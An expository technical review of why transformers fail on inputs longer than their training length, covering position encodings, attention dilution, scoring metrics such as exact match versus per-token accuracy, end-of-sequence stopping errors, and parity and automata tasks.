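# Sudden collapse and gradual decline in transformer accuracy beyond the training length

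## Accuracy by length and the two readings of a failure

A transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) and predicts the next one. Length generalization is its ability to solve problems longer than any in its training data, such as adding two 50-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most 40 digits. Most research on length generalization uses small algorithmic tasks, such as copying a string, sorting a list, adding two numbers, or deciding parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). Problems of these kinds have one right answer at every length, and a short program can generate as many new ones of a given length as an experiment needs.

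Experiments usually produce an accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against test length n. Let L be the training length, the length of the longest problem in the training data. A well-trained model is close to perfect up to L. Past L, accuracy may fall to near zero, or to the level of guessing, within a few lengths, which is called a cliff. It may also decline over many lengths with no single breaking point, which is called gradual decay.

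The shape of an accuracy curve gives some evidence about why a model fails beyond its training length. A sudden collapse suggests that the model can no longer find the right places in its input, while a gradual decline suggests that it never had a general procedure. But the shape also depends on how the experimenter constructed the curve and scored the answers.

### How an accuracy curve is made

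In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) follow a typical procedure. They draw the length of each training problem uniformly between 1 and L and train until the model reliably solves problems of those lengths. They then test it on new problems at each test length, using greedy decoding, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and appends the most probable one to the text. An answer counts as right only if every output token is right (exact match). The share of right answers at length n is one point on the accuracy curve.

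Other groups depart from this recipe. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, trained models on lengths up to 40 and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The models produced the whole answer in one pass. The main table gives a single average over all 460 unseen lengths, for the best of 30 runs (ten seeds, each with three learning rates). A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights or data order. Guessing scores 50% in that table even for duplicating a string, so the score must be per-token accuracy, the share of output tokens that are right. The best figure for string duplication is about 75%. A model would get that average if it were perfect up to length 270 and guessed from there on, or if its accuracy fell evenly from 100% to 50% across the whole range. Distinguishing a sudden failure from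 a slow one therefore requires the curves in the paper's appendix.

Papers on addition also differ in how they report results. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the mean of three runs, while *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) mostly plots the best of ten runs. Averaging over runs and the choice of test problems within one length can both change the shape of a curve.

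### How a transformer locates a token

A transformer moves information between tokens by attention. An attention head computes a vector called the query for the token it is processing, and a key and a value for every token it may read from. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. This calculation doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so most designs add a position encoding, which gives the network information about each token's position.

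Learned absolute encodings assign one trained vector to each position and add it to the token's own vector at the input. An older variant computes the position vector from sines and cosines, so it is defined even at positions not seen in training. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions. Their dot product depends only on the difference between these angles, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens.

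Additive relative biases add a number to the attention score according to distance, without changing the vectors. ALiBi uses a penalty proportional to distance, at a rate set before training. T5 learns a number for each range of distances, with one shared number for everything past a cutoff. FIRE computes the number with a small network. The network's input is the logarithm of the distance divided by the logarithm of the reading token's own position (both slightly adjusted), which stays between 0 and 1 however long the sequence gets. A model can also do without any position encoding. In the usual decoder-only transformer, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the network can work out positions from that asymmetry.

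### Failure by position

The case for blaming positions is easiest to see in addition. Zhou, Alon and colleagues split the task into finding the two digits to add and then summing them with the carry from the previous column. The sum has only 200 possible inputs, since each digit can take ten values and the carry is 0 or 1. Their 30 million training problems cover all of these many times over, and every column in a 41-digit problem could also appear in a 40-digit one. The longer problem differs in having a position past L. If the model has learned the rule for a single column, it should make no errors up to L, and any errors should begin just after it.

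Ruoss and colleagues stated in 2023 that positions beyond the longest training sequence lie outside the training distribution, and that this also holds for relative encodings because longer inputs contain longer distances. McLeish and colleagues hypothesized that representing a digit's place in an addition problem is harder for transformers than the adding itself.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head to output the token a fixed number of places before the last one. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05. With learned absolute vectors and a target one place back, accuracy was 1.00 within the trained range and about 0.07 outside it. Accuracy drops because gradient descent never adjusts the vector for a position such as 20, which isn't used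 in training. That vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training rule penalizes large weights. The head still attends most to a position inside the trained range. Stretching the table of vectors to cover the longer input, or reusing the last trained vector, left accuracy at chance.

Untrained positions can cause a sudden collapse in accuracy, but Ruoss and colleagues do not claim that every untrained position does. They write that the mismatch grows as the test sequence gets longer, which would fit a gradual decline just as well. They also attribute failure to attention becoming less concentrated on long inputs.

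### Failure by missing procedure

In the rival account, the model has learned no rule that works at every length. Instead, it has stored many fragments of worked problems and solves new problems by matching them to those fragments. A problem slightly longer than the training data still consists largely of familiar fragments, but a much longer one has a smaller share of them. Accuracy should therefore decline gradually as problems get longer, with no abrupt change at L.

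Dziri, Lu and colleagues, who wrote *Faith and Fate* (2023), are the best-known proponents of this view. They represented tasks such as multi-digit multiplication as computation graphs, in which each node is an intermediate result and the edges show which results feed into which. For the steps a model wrote out, they checked whether the entire calculation leading up to a node also occurred in the training data. It did significantly more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that pattern matching works well at low complexity and less well as problems grow. This is a correlation, however, and it may arise because deep calculations are both rarer and harder. A second finding is harder to explain away. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error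 in the written steps. A model that was carrying out the procedure would seldom reach the right answer after making an error.

However, the pattern-matching account predicts a gradual decline, and *Faith and Fate*, the best-known case for that account, rests partly on something close to a sudden collapse. *Faith and Fate* fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and accuracy was nearly perfect on the trained sizes but dropped sharply on larger ones.

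Dziri and colleagues also give a separate argument for decline, which is easily confused with the first. If a task needs n independent applications of some operation, and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, then the probability of a right final answer is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ + c, where c allows for wrong pieces that happen to combine into the right result. This bound falls exponentially with n. The argument does not assume pattern matching. A model that has the right procedure but makes a mistake on one step in a hundred also satisfies its assumptions, so gradual decay cannot by itself show that the procedure is missing.

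Papers in this literature usually leave implicit the step from the shape of an accuracy curve to the cause of the failure. Zhou, Alon and colleagues state the premise about finite column sums but don't infer a cause from a curve's shape, and *Faith and Fate* argues from computation graphs. The shape test comes from comparing what the two accounts would predict.

### When finding the place is part of the procedure

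The two accounts also overlap, because most algorithms include instructions about where to read. To add two numbers written one after the other, a model must find the digit in the second number that matches the current digit of the first. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made this point precise with RASP-L, a small programming language whose programs correspond to computations that a transformer can represent easily at all lengths. RASP-L allows a program to compare two positions and to step to the next or previous one. It forbids other arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index to find the middle of the prompt, because position vectors that support this for 20 tokens may not support it for 50. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks with a short RASP-L program. Counting from one number to another has such a program, and a model trained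 on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect at 100, which is evidence against the claim that transformers can only match patterns. Ordinary addition has no such program, because it requires index arithmetic. If a model has learned a way of computing where to read that works only for the trained lengths, its failure can be described equally well as an index failure (the right rule for each step, applied to the wrong place) or as a missing procedure.

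Index failures are more usefully divided into two kinds. In the first, a position value or a distance never occurred in training, as with the absolute vectors of Singh and colleagues. In the second, every position involved occurred in training, but the model selects the wrong one. For example, to copy a string of n symbols, a model must always read the symbol about n places back. A model trained on strings of up to 20 symbols has processed pairs of tokens almost 40 places apart, counting input and output together. A distance of 25 therefore occurred in its training, but it never had to read from that far back.

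Training on every position prevents only the failures caused by untrained position values. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues packed several problems into each training text and shifted the text at random within the model's window so that every position vector would be trained. On plain addition, their models still did no better than chance five or more tokens past the training length. Zhou, Alon and colleagues examined the errors of models trained on additions of up to 10 digits, without marker tokens to help match the digits. When given 11 digits, these models often added the digits next to the right ones. Writing each pair of matching digits side by side did not help; the errors moved to neighbouring places in the output.

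*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reports the same contrast under controlled conditions. At three times their training length, one-layer, one-head models with rotary encoding scored 0.87 to 0.93 when the target was always the previous token, but 0.09 to 0.16 when the distance to the target grew with the input, as in copying and reversing. The pattern held for training lengths of 10, 20 and 40. A relative encoding lets a model reuse a fixed distance on longer inputs, but it doesn't help when the model must compute the distance from the input's length.

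Models can sometimes stay accurate beyond the training length if they select tokens by content. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), models that located their target by its symbol kept over 90% accuracy up to length 850, about 53 times the training length, while models that located it by position barely generalized.

There is one more result from Singh and colleagues that fits neither account. On the same task, with rotary encoding in place of absolute vectors, the head's attention peaked at the correct distance for every seed and every length. Accuracy nonetheless sank from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. The softmax weights must sum to one, and every added token takes a small share. The weight on the target is

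a(n) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) r),

where r is the average weight of a non-target token relative to the target. The curve they fitted to the measured peak of attention puts it at about 0.87 for length 16 and 0.54 for length 48. Here the rule is right and the place is right, and accuracy decays gradually all the same. In T5-style models, where distant tokens share one bias, the same dilution took accuracy from 1.00 down to 0.44.

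### What the score does to the curve

Suppose an answer has m tokens, and let pᵢ be the probability that token i is right given that all tokens before it are right. The probability that the whole answer is right is then the product p₁p₂…pₘ, whether or not errors are independent. If errors are independent and equally likely at every token, each pᵢ equals the per-token accuracy p, and exact-match accuracy is pᵐ.

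| Output tokens m | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |

Each of the three columns describes a model with a constant error rate, but they look very different. At p = 0.99, exact match halves about every 69 tokens, which looks like gradual decline on a plot up to length 100. At p = 0.90, it halves about every 6.6 tokens, which looks like a collapse. We can therefore infer the error rate from the steepness of the curve, but little about its cause.

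Exact match alone cannot produce a cliff at L if the error rate is constant and the model outputs one token per unit of length. Under those conditions, doubling the length squares the accuracy, so a model that scores 0.98 at length 40 scores 0.96 at length 80. A fall from near-perfect to near-zero just past L therefore means that the error rate rose there, but exact match greatly exaggerates the size of the change. An accuracy of 0.98 at length 40 corresponds to a per-token accuracy p of 0.9995. If p drops by about five points, to 0.95, as soon as problems exceed 40 tokens, exact match falls to 0.12 at length 41.

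Taking logarithms removes most of the distortion. With n output tokens and a constant error rate,

log A(n) = n log p,

where A(n) is exact match at length n. This is a straight line whose slope gives the error rate. Suppose instead that the error rate is constant up to L and that only the tokens past place L are less reliable, with accuracy q. Then

log A(n) = L log p + (n − L) log q,

which is two straight lines meeting in a kink at L. If the whole answer becomes less reliable once n exceeds L, the line jumps downward at L and continues more steeply. A plain accuracy plot squeezes all of these into a fall towards zero. The log plot has a practical limit, since zero has no logarithm: with 1,000 test problems per length, no right answers at all is still compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 0.003, and the line has to stop there.

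The warning about exact match comes from a debate about model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined claims that language models acquire certain abilities abruptly as they grow. They assumed that the error on a single token falls smoothly as the number of parameters increases, and showed that raising per-token accuracy to the power of the answer's length makes the improvement look sudden. They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to rise abruptly with model size under exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the target grew from one to five digits, as pᵐ predicts, though five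 digits is a short range for testing an exponential.

Later work has disputed how widely this point applies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a threshold remained on two multiple-choice benchmarks even with continuous scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that edit distance is a doubtful measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 is only one edit away from the correct sum of 9724 but is wrong by 7,000. This objection is fair if the question is whether the model can add. It matters less for diagnosing a failure, because a single wrong digit and a wholly garbled answer are different symptoms, and exact match scores both as zero.

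The derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues sets aside answers with missing or surplus tokens, which is a more serious gap for problems past L. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that with encodings other than FIRE, their models systematically misidentified where an addition starts or ends and stopped too early. An answer that stops one digit short fails exact match even if every written digit is right. Per-token accuracy can also mislead, because one digit dropped near the start shifts all the later ones out of position, and a nearly correct answer can then score about as low as guessing.

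Errors are not really independent either. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) notes that an early mistake corrupts later steps and predicts that the formula will overestimate success on long tasks. This is plausible when p is measured on short problems and the error rate rises on longer ones. When p is the average share of correct tokens in the long answers, the formula underestimates success instead. For example, if half the answers are entirely correct and half are entirely wrong, p and exact match are both 0.5, but pᵐ is practically zero.

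Measurements on large language models since 2025 confirm that the error rate varies with length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that step accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few decisive tokens carry most of the risk and that their number grows more slowly than the text, which would make the log plot flatten out. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted an error rate that grows exponentially with the length of the output. With such a rate, accuracy holds up for a while and then drops steeply around the length at which the error rate approaches one. The drop can look like a cliff, but the growth of the error rate determines where it occurs, and on a log plot the line bends steadily downward with no kink at the training length L.

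## Copying and lookup by position: what a known position failure looks like

In copying and lookup by position, the only difficulty is reading from the right place. The symbols are random, and a model that finds the right token only has to repeat it. When a model fails at these tasks on longer inputs, we already know roughly what went wrong, so we can check how that cause shapes the accuracy curve.

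### One fault under two scores

Besides the single attention head described earlier, Singh and colleagues trained a small standard transformer, with two layers of four heads each, to shift a sequence by three places, so that output token i equals input token i − 3. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it at lengths 12, 16, 24, 32 and 48. With rotary encoding, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to length 48. With learned absolute vectors, per-token accuracy fell to 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at length 32 and 0.37 at length 48.

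The model had learned the shift. It applied the rule correctly at the first 16 places and guessed at the rest, where the position vectors were untrained. The trained share of the sequence, 16/n, is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 at the three lengths, close to the measured values. Plotted against length, those measured values look like gradual decay, so the shape test would wrongly suggest a missing procedure.

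The match becomes closer if we allow for lucky guesses and for the first three outputs, which have no input token three places back. If the score leaves those three out, 13 of the n − 3 remaining places are trained, and per-token accuracy is

A(n) = (13 + (n − 16)c) / (n − 3),

where c is the chance of guessing a token correctly. Setting c to 0.11 reproduces all three measurements to two decimals. That rate would correspond to a vocabulary of about nine symbols; Singh and colleagues describe theirs only as small.

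Under the same assumptions, an exact match requires every guess past place 16 to be right. If the guesses are independent, the exact match rate would have been c raised to the power n − 16.

| Test length n | 16/n | Per-token accuracy, calculated | Per-token accuracy, measured | Exact match, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | – | 0.11 |
| 18 | 0.89 | 0.88 | – | 0.01 |
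| 24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00000002 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | practically 0 |
| 48 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | practically 0 |

This model's exact-match accuracy collapses suddenly, although the same fault lowers its other score only gradually. In a test set of 512 sequences, the size that Singh and colleagues used, we would expect about 56 exact matches at length 17, six at length 18 and fewer than one at length 19.

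Per-token accuracy could not have shown a sudden drop as length increased here, whatever the fault. Each token in this model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the output at place 10 is the same whether the sequence has 16 tokens or 48. Accuracy at length n is therefore the average accuracy over the first n places, and one additional token can lower it only slightly. Plotting accuracy against place within a long sequence is more informative. According to Singh and colleagues, the model was right wherever both the reading token and its target had trained positions, and at chance elsewhere, which produces a step at place 16 in such a plot.

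The attention weights confirm the cause. With rotary encoding, the head responsible for the shift attended most to the token three places back, and its attention profile at length 48 matched the one at length 16. With absolute vectors, the corresponding head's attention also peaked three places back within the trained range, but at length 48 it was spread over many tokens. The accuracy of the single head described earlier dropped straight to about 0.07 because that head produced only one token per sequence, so there were no easy early positions to raise the average.

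### Looking up a position that the input names

In the shift task, each position vector was either trained or untrained, so accuracy by place fell in one step. Attention can also miss its target by an amount that grows with the position. Zhu and Chiang (2026) analysed this kind of error in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, using a task called INDEX. The input is a string of n random bits followed by a number k, and the model must return bit k.

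Their transformer has one layer and one head, and represents position j by the two numbers j and j². To return bit k, the head needs an attention score that is highest at j = k. One such score is

−(j − k)² = −j² + 2jk − k².

The term k² is the same for every token, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. The head therefore needs a fixed negative weight on j² and a weight on j that is proportional to k. Training finds these weights only approximately. For a token Δ places from the target, Zhu and Chiang derive the difference between its score and the target's score:

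g(k + Δ) − g(k) = Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ).

Here χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the trained weights. The difference must be negative for every Δ other than zero, or another token will score at least as high as the target. In the ideal solution, χ, ℓ and φ are zero and δ is negative, so the scores form a symmetric peak around the target. If χ or ℓ is slightly above or below zero, the first bracket tilts the scores and moves the peak to one side. The tilt from ℓ grows in proportion to k, and the tilt from χ grows with k².

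Training may not reveal the error. Suppose, for example, that δ = −1, ℓ = φ = 0, and χ = 0.0001. At k = 51, the peak is about a quarter of a place from the target, so the target still has the highest score, and this remains true up to k = 70. At k = 511, the peak is about 27 places off. A model with this error could answer every question correctly on strings of up to 51 bits and still misread most positions in a string of 511.

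As a result, accuracy declines gradually. If k is equally likely to be any position, and a wrongly chosen bit matches the right one half the time, accuracy at any length n above 70 is 0.5 + 35/n. This is 0.84 at length 103, 0.73 at 153 and 0.57 at 511. Longer strings contain more positions for which the error matters, but the model can still read the early positions. Softmax smooths the decline further, because the head divides its attention between the target and a neighbour when their scores are almost equal.

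Zhu and Chiang trained 20 models on lengths from 1 to 51. At length 511, average accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model would score this by reading the right bit for about 19% of the questions and guessing on the rest. Zhu and Chiang describe the decline past the trained range as rapid, which is consistent with drift because a curve of the form 0.5 + 35/n falls fastest at its start. They could not have identified the cause from the shape of the decline alone, so they tested it in two other ways.

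First, they computed χ and ℓ from the weights of 100 trained models, 20 at each of five training lengths. Models with smaller errors were more accurate on longer strings. The rank correlations with accuracy were −0.66 for χ and −0.52 for ℓ, after scaling each by the training length to match its growth with k. Second, they changed the model to stop one of the errors from growing. In the part of the score that multiplies j², they passed the contribution of k through a bounded function. This removes the k² tilt and leaves the one proportional to k. With the same random seeds, training batches and starting weights, average accuracy at length 511 rose to 85.1%. The gain depended on the training length. Models trained on at most 11 bits improved only from 57.2% to 63.4% at length 111.

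The modification is better evidence than the correlations because it removes one source of error without changing the task or the data. Zhu and Chiang found it by calculating the share of weight settings, within fixed bounds, that solve every problem of length n. For the original model, this share shrinks like 1/n³, because χ must lie in a range that narrows like 1/n² and ℓ in one that narrows like 1/n. For the modified model, it shrinks only like 1/n. The calculation doesn't account for which settings gradient descent tends to find, and its ranking was wrong in one of their comparisons, where the task was to decide whether most bits in a string are ones.

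A control task in the same paper shows that untrained position values do not always cause failure. When Zhu and Chiang trained the original model to return the first bit of the string, it reached 100% accuracy at length 511, although it had again seen no position past 51 in training. However, the target in this task is always at position 1, so attention scores that fall steadily with distance from it work at any length.

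Attention can also spread to other tokens while its peak stays on the target. Singh and colleagues measured this dilution, which depends on the width of the head. They trained single heads with rotary encoding to return the token two places before the last one, again on at most 16 tokens. A head with 64 dimensions scored 1.00 at length 48. A head with 16 dimensions scored 1.00 at length 16, 0.64 at length 32 and 0.41 at length 48. A narrower head has fewer rotation frequencies, so its attention peak is broader and the weight on the target shrinks faster as tokens are added.

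Singh and colleagues also removed the softmax from the 64-dimensional head and used the raw scores as weights. Accuracy was then 0.96 at length 16 but 0.09 at length 32, close to the 0.05 expected from guessing. Training constrains the raw scores only at distances that occur in training, so they can take almost any value at longer distances. All three heads used the same task and encoding, but accuracy stayed flat in one, declined gradually in another and collapsed in the one without softmax.

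### Predicting which position rules carry over

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* proposes a way to predict, without training a transformer, whether a position rule will work on longer inputs. The method considers only the part of the attention score that depends on position. It fits that part to the task at the training length, so that the right token scores highest, and then applies the same scoring function to a sequence of a longer length L. The fraction α_L is the share of new positions at which the right token still scores highest, with ties counted as failures.

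For the task of returning the previous token with rotary encoding, α_L is 1. The fitted position score peaks at distance 1, and adding tokens to the sequence doesn't move the peak.

For copying, α_L is 0 because the distance to the target grows with the sequence. If length includes both the string and its copy, the target is 10 places back at length 20 and 30 places back at length 60. A scoring function with a single highest peak, at distance c, selects the token c places back wherever that many tokens are available. It therefore selects the correct token in sequences of about 2c tokens and the wrong one in all longer sequences.

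The same argument applies within the trained range. The transformers in this paper trained on lengths from 10 to 20, so copying required distances from 5 to 10, and a single fixed peak cannot cover all of them. None of the one-layer, one-head models averaged above 80% on copying even at trained lengths, so their low scores at length 60, reported in the previous section, are not a collapse past L. We can't tell this from only a score at three times the training length, which is a good reason to include the trained lengths in any accuracy curve.

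When α_L is 1, attention peaks at the right position, but the answer can still be wrong. At length 60, α_L was 1 for both tasks in trained models with rotary encoding, yet their accuracy averaged 1.00 when the target was five places back and only 0.87, as already mentioned, when it was the previous token. Singh and colleagues also found lower accuracy at distance 1 than at distance 2. They explain that for the adjacent token, the position score is centred on the reading token, and other terms have to suppress that token. Attention on the target then falls faster as the sequence grows. The same mechanism probably explains the 0.87, though the experiments did not test this.

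Intermediate values of α_L can hide a sudden drop, just as per-token accuracy did in the shift task. When the task is to return the first token, the fitted rotary score gives an α_L of 0.80 at length 30, 0.40 at length 40 and 0.20 at length 60. These are shares of 10, 20 and 40 new places, so the fitted head is right at eight of the first ten places past the training length and at none of the next 30. The trained transformers had an accuracy of only 0.13 at length 30, so they had evidently learned a different scoring function from the one in the calculation. α_L therefore sometimes predicts success where a trained model fails.

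It also predicts failure where a trained model succeeds, mainly because attention can match content as well as position. In the induction task, for example, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. No rule based on position alone can do this, so α_L is 0 for every encoding. Two-layer models with ALiBi nevertheless reached 0.84 at length 60. The other encodings did worse, with 0.43 for rotary encoding and 0.27 for learned absolute vectors, because the mechanism still needs a head that reliably finds the previous token.

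Copying can work in a similar way, with the model finding the symbol it has just written in the original string and reading the one after it. If symbols repeat, as they did in these experiments with a vocabulary of 12, a single symbol isn't enough to identify the position in the string. The paper states that two heads in one layer can solve copying if one serves as an anchor and the other matches content. But the trained models, with two layers and four heads per layer, scored 0.14 at length 60 with rotary encoding, so training doesn't necessarily find a solution that exists. The theory excludes tasks such as sorting, where the target depends on the tokens' values.

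### Stopping at the wrong length

A model that writes its answer token by token usually stops by producing a special end-of-sequence token (EOS), which it learns to place from the training examples. If it always stops at or before a trained length, its exact-match accuracy is zero on all longer answers.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated this failure from errors in the content of the answer. They used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model translates into actions. For instance, "walk left twice" becomes a left turn, a step, a left turn and a step. They trained the models on answers up to a cutoff length and tested them on longer ones. They scored each model once when it chose where to stop, and once when they blocked the end token and cut the answer at the correct length. They also trained models without an end token.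 The table gives the transformers' median exact match over five runs.

| Longest training answer | Model chooses where to stop | Correct length imposed | Trained without end token, correct length imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 36 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In the row for 36 tokens, the median exact-match score was 0.00 when the models decided where to stop and 1.00 when they had to continue to the correct length, which shows how misleading exact match can be. Each score in the table combines all test lengths, so the table doesn't show how accuracy changes with length. But a score of zero across all of them rules out a gradual decline over those lengths. Models usually answer SCAN commands of trained length almost perfectly, so an accuracy curve would show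 a sudden drop at the cutoff.

The shorter cutoffs also removed some kinds of command from training. With a cutoff of 22 actions, the model never sees commands such as "walk around left thrice", which need 24. About 80% of the test commands for that cutoff contain this pattern. Imposing the right output length corrects stopping errors but cannot teach the model a kind of command it has never seen, which helps explain why the score stayed near 0.5.

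Learning to predict the end token can also harm the content of the answer. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. Leaving the end token out of their training raised accuracy at the 22-token cutoff from 0.18 to 0.61, with the correct length imposed in both cases. Newman and colleagues found that once an LSTM favoured the end token, its internal state stopped changing, so it was unlikely to continue correctly. Transformers gained only 0.05 at that cutoff and at most 0.28 at any other, so most of their failure on SCAN came from stopping at the wrong point.

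The result was less clear for natural language. Newman and colleagues trained transformers on German-to-English translations of at most 15 tokens and tested them on longer sentences. Choosing the best stopping point for each translation raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 5.2 to 10.4. The score on sentences of trained length was about 26, so early stopping explained only part of the loss.

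Early stopping can produce almost the same curves as untrained position vectors. Suppose a model copies the first 16 tokens of every string correctly and then ends its answer. If missing tokens count as wrong, its per-token accuracy on a string of n > 16 tokens is 16/n, and its exact match is zero. The shift model of Singh and colleagues cannot have failed in this way, because it produces one output for every input token. For a model that can end its own output, an experimenter can block the end token and score the tokens that follow. If those tokens are correct, stopping early was the only fault. If their accuracy is at chance, the model also failed to find the right position to read from.

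## Parity, automata and sorting: what remains when positions are trained or removed

Copying requires a model to read from the right place, whereas parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so 0110 and 1100 have the same parity because both contain two ones. Position encoding can still cause errors on parity, since an untrained position vector changes the network's input at every place past L. Researchers have removed this cause either by training every position that the tests will use or by leaving out the encoding, so any failure that remains needs another explanation.

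### Why one pass has no simple rule for parity

The obvious way to check parity is to read the bits one at a time and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This takes n sequential steps for n bits, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers regardless of input length. In the study that introduced RASP-L, Zhou and colleagues describe the parallel alternative, which is to add up all the bits and check whether the sum is odd.

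An attention head that weights all tokens equally can output k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the length of the string. That is enough to decide whether most of the bits are ones, because the threshold is 1/2 at every length. It is much less useful for parity, because the answer changes whenever k goes up by one, which moves k/n by only 1/n. The same fraction can also require different answers. For example, five ones in 40 bits is odd and ten ones in 80 bits is even, though both give 0.125. The network therefore has to make finer distinctions for longer strings and take the length into account.

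*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a hand-constructed one-layer solution for parity. Attention sums the bits, and the feedforward part of the layer stores whether each possible sum is odd or even. Longer strings need more feedforward units, and a layer built for sums up to 40 has no entry for 41. Units with a periodic response, such as a sine, would remove this limit. A single pass can therefore express parity, but a standard transformer has no simple rule for it that works at every length.

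### Parity with every position trained

Zhou and colleagues tested parity with the packed and shifted training texts described earlier, which train every position vector in the model's window. Accuracy was still at chance on strings five or more bits longer than the training length. The answer is a single bit, so exact match can't have exaggerated the failure. The training method didn't cause it either, since models trained the same way on up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 distinct tokens perfectly, and models trained on lists of at least 35 numbers sorted 50 numbers well.

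Unfamiliar counts of ones can't explain such an early failure. If L is 40, a random string of 45 bits usually has between 16 and 29 ones, and the training strings include all of these counts. A model that counted the ones and looked up the answer would still be right at length 45. The models must have used a method that also depended on the string's length, as they would if they worked from k/n. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

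The result is a sudden collapse only if the models had learned parity up to length L. Zhou and colleagues trained their models to convergence "where possible", and note that transformers in many other studies could not fit parity even on the training strings once these exceeded some length. If a model does fit the trained lengths, untrained positions cannot explain the drop in accuracy beyond them.

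They then let the model write out intermediate steps (a scratchpad) and put a distinct marker (an index hint) before each bit. For the prompt a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, the correct output is + c − d +. The model starts with a plus sign for "even", then writes the marker of each 1 in turn, followed by the new parity. The last sign is the answer. Each step now requires only the latest sign and the marker of the next 1.

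This let models solve strings longer than those they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models for each training length and tested them all on 50-bit strings. Some of the models trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfectly accurate, as were most of those with training lengths above 35 and all of those with a training length of 40. A 50-bit string with 25 ones requires 51 output tokens, all of which must be right. The tests used only one length, so they don't show at what length accuracy eventually falls.

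The improvement is good evidence that the model failed because it lacked a procedure. Once it can store the running parity in its own output, it has a simple rule to learn, and the failure at length 50 disappears. However, the markers also make the next bit easier to find, so the experiment changed two things at once. Written steps don't always help. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string, a scratchpad made the final answers less accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a short RASP-L program for that scratchpad.

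### Shortcuts in automata

Parity is one of the simplest tasks for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states where each input symbol determines the move from one state to the next. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output the automaton's state after every symbol. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces T steps of the automaton with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

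Such a network can combine moves instead of following the states one by one. It works out the joint effect of symbols 1 and 2, of symbols 3 and 4, and so on, then combines these pairs into fours, eights and so on. A sequence of 100 symbols takes seven rounds. For many automata, including parity, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length if the layers can be made wide enough. This kind of shortcut can be exactly right. When models were trained on sequences of 100 symbols, the best of 20 runs gave the right state more than 99% of the time for each of 19 automata.

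Liu and colleagues trained models on parity with random strings of 40 bits and tested them on 8 to 128 bits, averaging over about 25 runs. Transformer accuracy dropped sharply past 40 bits, while an LSTM stayed perfect. To avoid untrained positions at test time, they added a random number between 0 and 400 to all positions in each training batch. This raised accuracy on longer strings considerably, and removing the position encoding also helped, but neither change fully solved the problem. They found the same pattern in a second task, tracking nested brackets of two kinds up to four deep.

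Untrained positions therefore caused some, but not all, of the sharp drop. Liu and colleagues call them "a major contributor" but don't estimate their share. Their experiments couldn't have measured it, because shifting the positions also changes something else.

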